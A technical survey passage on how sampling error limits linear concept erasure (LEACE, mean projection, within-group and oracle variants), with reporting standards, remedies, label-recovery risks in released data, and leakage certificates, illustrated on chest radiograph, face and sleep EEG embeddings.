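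Even with a perfect split, repeatedly using the test set to choose between models biases the results. In Roth's study, choosing the best of ten models by their test scores raised the average AUROC by 0.040. Someone developing an eraser looks for low scores, so the bias is downward. Suppose ten erasers all leave a true AUROC of 0.55, and the test set has 200 examples of each class. If the measurements were independent, the lowest would average about 0.51. They are usually correlated because they share test examples, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

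He and colleagues used 20% of the people in CelebA for all their exploratory work and kept the other 80% sealed until they had written down their hypotheses, splits, attackers and criteria for success. They had no sealed portion of the radiographs, and they disclose that earlier results on the same data had suggested one of the hypotheses. Jin and colleagues disclose that they had evaluated 1,865 configurations on the official test sets during the project. They left those results out of their main tables and made new divisions within the official training data. This was a reasonable fix, though those data were not completely fresh either, and they call their results on real video features exploratory.

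### What a paper must report

Jin and colleagues ask papers that count erased directions to state the probe's loss and penalty, the covariance estimator, the sample, the rule for score direction, the stopping rule and the policy on test data. A claim that an eraser has removed a concept needs most of these and some others:

- **Sizes.** The number of dimensions, and the number of positives and negatives used for the eraser, the attacker and the test. Without the attacker's sample size, readers cannot tell a good eraser from a starved attacker.
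- **Separation.** The unit of splitting, the number of units in each set, and whether any unit appears in more than one. If the eraser and the attacker share data, the paper should say so next to the result.
- **Choices.** Which data determined the layer, the eraser's settings, the attacker's penalty and the point at which training stopped.
- **Methods.** The eraser's formula, including any shrinkage or cutoff for small variances, and the attacker's type, loss, penalty and feature scaling.
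- **Comparisons.** The same attacker's score before erasure, and its score when it trains on shuffled labels.
- **Scoring.** How the paper fixes the direction of the scores and combines the folds, and which sources of variation its intervals include.
- **Test use.** How many erasers and attackers the researchers tried on the test data, and whether they fixed the analysis beforehand.
- **The eraser in question.** Whether the scores belong to the eraser that people will actually use, or to others fitted in the same way on less data.

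## Ways to reduce leakage from a limited sample

A better formula for the eraser would not remove the estimation error. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study two data sources whose means differ, which is the same problem as two classes. Assuming that the sampling error is normal and equally large in every direction, they prove that no linear map that deletes one direction leaves a smaller worst-case share of the squared class difference than mean projection does. With κ = np(1 − p)Δ², that share lies between (d − 1)/(d + κ) and d/(d + κ), in line with the earlier approximation for R. LEACE deletes the same direction and leaves the same share.

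To do better, whoever fits the eraser needs more information about the direction of δ, or has to give up more of the representation.

### More labelled examples

New examples should come from the rarer class first, because it contributes most to τ. For the chest radiographs, 1,000 more images with a tube would lower τ from 0.58 to 0.36 and the best linear attacker's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.66. If a positive example costs c times as much as a negative one, the cheapest way to reach a given τ is to collect √c negatives per positive. For example, if positives cost nine times as much, the best ratio is three negatives per positive.

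Extra positives do not bias the eraser, because it estimates each class mean separately, but they must be typical of their class. If they come only from the clearest cases, the estimated direction will be wrong no matter how many there are.

More examples from the same people help much less than examples from new people. Aimoldin and colleagues used recordings of people who slept wearing both a clinical EEG system and a headband, and removed the average difference between the two devices. They fitted the eraser on some participants and measured the share of the squared difference left in others. With one participant, even 128 half-minute recordings left 69%. Four participants left about half, and 32 left 12.5%. In these data, if recruiting a participant costs as much as 100 recordings, the best plan is to take about 33 recordings from each.

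Updating an eraser as data arrive is easy. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the running statistics in EleutherAI's library take memory proportional to d². Mean projection takes less, since it stores only a count and a sum for each class.

Releasing two differently erased versions of the same records can expose the concept. Suppose a hospital erases one direction from its patients' vectors and releases them, then erases an improved direction from the same original vectors and releases those too. Each version lacks a different direction, so together they contain everything in the original vectors. A linear probe trained on both versions side by side can then find the concept as easily as before erasure. The hospital should apply the new eraser only to new records or to the already erased versions of old ones.

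### Fewer dimensions

Since leakage grows with d, one could compress the representation before fitting the eraser, for instance to its leading principal components. This step doesn't use the concept label, so it can use unlabelled data. In the sleep recordings, halving the device difference took about 4 participants with 28 dimensions, 6 with 58, 8 with 118 and 12 with 236.

If the hospital releases only the compressed vectors, without the discarded components, estimation error acts in fewer dimensions and any part of the concept outside those dimensions is removed. This also removes any task information outside those dimensions, and principal components are chosen for their variance rather than their usefulness for the task.

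If the hospital instead uses the compressed vectors only to find the concept direction, and releases the full vectors, erasure does not remove the part of δ in the other components. If the two sets of components are uncorrelated within each class, the squared length of that part in whitened coordinates adds to R. The table shows the best linear attacker's AUROC for the earlier example with 768 dimensions, balanced classes and Δ = 2, with the eraser fitted on 100 components.

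| Fitting and release | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on all 768, release all | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fit on 100, release only those 100 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fit on 100, release all, 5% of Δ² outside the 100 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Fit on 100, release all, 10% of Δ² outside the 100 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

With 10,000 examples, fitting the eraser in 100 dimensions and releasing all 768 is worthwhile only if less than about 6% of the squared difference between the class means lies outside the 100. With 100,000 examples the limit is below 1%, because more data reduce the estimation error but not the difference outside the 100 dimensions. The class means also no longer match on the fitting sample, so a probe on that sample would reveal the remaining difference.

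### A second eraser on a second sample

After one eraser has left a residual, it seems natural to fit another on fresh data and remove what remains. Let both samples have n examples and the same class proportions. The earlier formula says that the first eraser leaves R₁, with 1/R₁ ≈ 1/Δ² + 1/τ. The second eraser then faces a concept of squared strength R₁ and the same sampling error, so

$$\frac{1}{R_2} \approx \frac{1}{R_1} + \frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{1}{\Delta^2} + \frac{2}{\tau} .$$

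A single eraser fitted on all 2n examples has half the error variance, τ/2, and leaves exactly the same amount.

The two estimates can be written as δ + ξ₁ and δ + ξ₂. Removing both also removes their average, δ + (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/2, which is the pooled estimate, and their difference, ξ₁ − ξ₂, in which δ cancels. Removing both estimates therefore removes only one random direction more than the pooled eraser would. A random direction captures on average 1/(d − 1) of the remaining squared difference, or 0.13% when d = 768.

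With Δ = 2 and two samples of 5,000 examples, the eraser fitted to the first sample leaves a squared residual of 0.532, and the eraser fitted to the second lowers it to 0.2846. A single eraser fitted to all 10,000 examples leaves almost the same residual, 0.2850, and removes one fewer dimension. Splitting the 10,000 examples into 100 samples and removing one direction for each would lower the best attacker's AUROC only from 0.65 to 0.64.

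Aimoldin and colleagues prove more generally that any method that removes the sample mean difference and k − 1 other directions leaves (d − k)/(d − 1) of the residual left by removing the mean difference alone, averaged over all possible concept directions. This holds however the method chooses the other directions. Lowering the AUROC in this example from 0.65 to 0.55 without more data would require deleting about 683 of the 768 dimensions. Applying two erasers in a row makes sense when two hospitals cannot pool their patients' vectors, although exchanging class counts and sums would achieve the same result and delete one fewer dimension.

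Refitting on many samples and using only the most promising fit does little to reduce leakage. Aimoldin and colleagues allowed an eraser to act only when the estimated difference was unusually long, which is when its direction is most reliable. With 64 dimensions and κ = 32, using only one fit in 100,000 lowered the average residual share from 0.661 to 0.549.

### Fitting the eraser on the data to be released

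If a data custodian knows the concept label of every record it plans to release, it can fit the eraser on those records. The class means of the released records then match exactly, and estimation error matters only for records added later.

He and colleagues tested this on the chest radiographs, where 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without. LEACE therefore removes much of the information about the diagnosis along with the tube. On embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs, it lowered the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax probe from 0.907 to 0.731. Their within-group version, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), lowered it only to 0.865.

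In the main experiment, the erasers were fitted on other patients. In a later, exploratory analysis, the test patients were included in the fit, but the attacker's training data was still left out. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic attacker that predicts whether a patient has the tube, first among patients without a pneumothorax and then among those with one. DINOv2 is a general image model and BiomedCLIP is a biomedical one.

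| Eraser and fitting data | RAD-DINO | DINOv2 | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, other patients | 0.608 / 0.604 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.600 / 0.576 |
| LEACE, including the release | 0.564 / 0.530 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.560 / 0.526 |
| TC-LEACE, other patients | 0.651 / 0.594 | 0.666 / 0.585 | 0.635 / 0.575 |
| TC-LEACE, including the release | 0.502 / 0.483 | 0.539 / 0.507 | 0.497 / 0.496 |

The attacker stays above chance after LEACE, even when LEACE is fitted on the release, because LEACE equalizes the means over all patients, not within each diagnosis. This leakage comes from LEACE's target and would persist with unlimited data. TC-LEACE has the right target for this attacker, so nearly all of its leakage on new patients was estimation error. The 0.539 is less than two standard errors above chance because that group has so few tubes. Neither eraser stops a nonlinear attacker. A small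 neural network still reached 0.655 to 0.662 after erasure with TC-LEACE fitted on the release.

However, releasing data whose class means match exactly can reveal labels. Suppose the data contain two positives and two negatives in three dimensions. After erasure, the two positives have the same midpoint as the two negatives, so the four points form a parallelogram with each class at opposite ends of a diagonal. Anyone who sees the points can group them by class, and one known label then identifies the rest.

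The same happens with any release of at most d + 1 examples in general position. Only one set of weights, up to scale, then sums to zero and also makes the weighted sum of the erased vectors zero. These weights have one value for all positives and another for all negatives. In a larger release, the matching class means give d − 1 equations for the labels, so an attacker who already knows all but d − 1 labels can solve for the rest.

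An attacker who knows fewer labels can exploit the below-chance scores described in the previous section by reversing them. Suppose the release has 10,000 balanced examples with 768 dimensions, and the attacker knows 2,000 of the labels. By comparing the class means of those 2,000 examples and reversing the score, the attacker gets an AUROC of about 0.58 on the other 8,000. If the custodian had fitted the eraser on 10,000 different examples, the same attacker would reach about 0.56 for a strong concept. These figures are new calculations, not published results.

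This attack does not arise in the analysis by He and colleagues because their attacker learned from patients outside the fit. But a participating hospital whose own patients are in the release could carry it out. Adding many examples from outside the release to the fit removes the exact equations, but also the exact guarantee.

### Erasing within groups

TC-LEACE estimates a separate direction in each diagnosis group, and the size of the group's rarer class limits how accurate that direction is. Each of the four combinations of diagnosis and tube therefore needs enough examples, however large the total sample. For patients without a pneumothorax, the data used to estimate the 768-dimensional direction included only about 100 images with a tube.

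On new patients without a pneumothorax, the logistic attacker did better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608), although TC-LEACE targets differences within that group. Fitting on the release lowered the score to 0.502. To lower τ for this group from nearly 8 to 1, the hospital would need about 840 fitting images with a tube instead of 100.

Where such images are unavailable, one fallback is to assume that a tube changes the representation in the same way in both groups and to estimate a single difference from both together. If the assumption held exactly, weighting the two estimates by their precision would give a τ of about 1.4. Otherwise, part of the concept would remain in each group however large the sample. He and colleagues recommend erasing within groups mainly when the task and the concept are strongly associated. Across the face attributes with the weakest associations,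 TC-LEACE reduced the linear task probe's performance slightly more than LEACE did, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

### Erasers that use the label of each example

Oracle LEACE, which shifts each class by a fixed vector, needs the true label of every example it edits. Researchers working with a labelled dataset have those labels, but a deployed system usually doesn't. For example, a new radiograph arrives before anyone has recorded whether it shows a tube. Predicted labels are a poor substitute because, if they are wrong for a random 10% of each class, the edit removes only 80% of the estimated difference between the classes. More fitting data won't change that.

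Knowing the label also does not remove the estimation error. If the shift comes from an earlier sample, the difference left in new data is exactly the error in δ̂. The squared length of this error is about d/(np(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. For balanced classes with d = 768 and Δ = 2, an oracle eraser fitted on fewer than 768 examples leaves the classes further apart than they were before erasure. With 500 examples, the best linear attacker's AUROC would rise from 0.92 to 0.96.

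In the sleep recordings, with fewer than 12 participants and eight recordings from each, subtracting the estimated device difference was worse than doing nothing. Multiplying the estimate by κ/(d + κ) before subtracting it prevents this. However, Aimoldin and colleagues show that the result is then no better than mean projection in the worst case, so using the label saves a dimension but does not reduce the amount of data needed.

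Oracle LEACE can also write the label into the data. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers, the classes are balanced, and their means differ by 0.6. Oracle LEACE lowers every positive by 0.3 and raises every negative by 0.3. The means now match, but the digits after the decimal point reveal every label. EleutherAI reports that in preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on data edited this way often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It recommends the method mainly for frozen models, which cannot adapt to such traces.

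He et al. found the same kind of failure in a method others had proposed for radiograph embeddings, which uses regression to make the same kind of edit. Within diagnosis groups, the method raised a neural attacker's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. Much of the overall difference between images with and without a tube is a difference in diagnosis. Subtracting that difference from the embedding of a patient with a tube therefore removes signs of pneumothorax that other patients with the same diagnosis keep, which creates a new difference between them.

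### Certificates for new data

Unlike these remedies, a certificate gives an upper bound on the leakage that remains. The bound is calculated from a finite sample and holds with a stated probability. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains a certificate that covers every possible classifier, linear or not, by severely restricting the representation. A decision tree sorts inputs into k cells, and all inputs in a cell receive the same vector.

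The best possible attacker then has nothing to learn except which group is more common in each cell, relative to its overall share. The procedure bounds these quantities in three steps:

1. Bound the overall share of each group, using the training labels.
2. In each cell, bound each group's share from validation data that played no part in building the tree. Dividing the permitted error probability among the k cells makes all the bounds hold together.
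3. Average the cell bounds over a third set of data, and add a margin for the error in that average.

The result bounds the attacker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two groups. It also bounds the *demographic parity distance*, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, for any classifier trained on the cells. On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, one encoder had a measured distance of 26.2% and a 95% confidence bound of 39.1%, which implies that no attacker's balanced accuracy exceeds 69.6%. Another 24 classifiers trained on the same cells all stayed below the bound, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible.

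The certificate assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future data, but it assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution. According to Jovanović and colleagues, earlier approaches required additional assumptions, such as normally distributed groups, accurate density estimates or a limited family of classifiers.

The drawback is that the procedure allows only a small number of cells. With 20 balanced cells of 100 validation examples each, the bound on the parity distance would be about 0.3 even if the cells contained no information about the concept. The procedure does not apply to the output of LEACE, which takes a practically unlimited number of values. One could sort the erased vectors into cells and release only the cell each vector falls in, but this would discard most of what LEACE tries to preserve.

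Aimoldin and colleagues provide certificates that apply to mean projection and LEACE, but only for linear leakage. The simplest multiplies the squared length of the estimated class difference, in whitened coordinates, by np(1 − p). If the result is at least c/ε, the user can claim that at most a share ε of the squared class difference remains. Here c is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, about 834 for d = 768. The probability that the test passes and the claim is false is at most 5%.

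In the case with 10,000 examples and Δ = 2, the true remaining share is about 7%, and the test would support a claim of at most 8% in about 95% of samples. Converting that share into an AUROC also requires an upper limit on Δ. For a weaker signal, with 256 dimensions and κ = 128, an ordinary significance test detects the class difference almost every time, but the simple certificate has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of supporting a claim that at most half remains. That claim would be false, since about two thirds remains. A refined version of the certificate has a lower threshold and passes more often.

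These certificates assume independent, normal errors that are equally large in every direction after whitening. They allow for an unknown overall noise level, but not for estimating the covariance matrix from the same few examples, as is usual with neural representations. They also assume a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who updates the eraser with each new batch and stops the first time it passes the test has many chances to pass by luck, and would need a stricter threshold.
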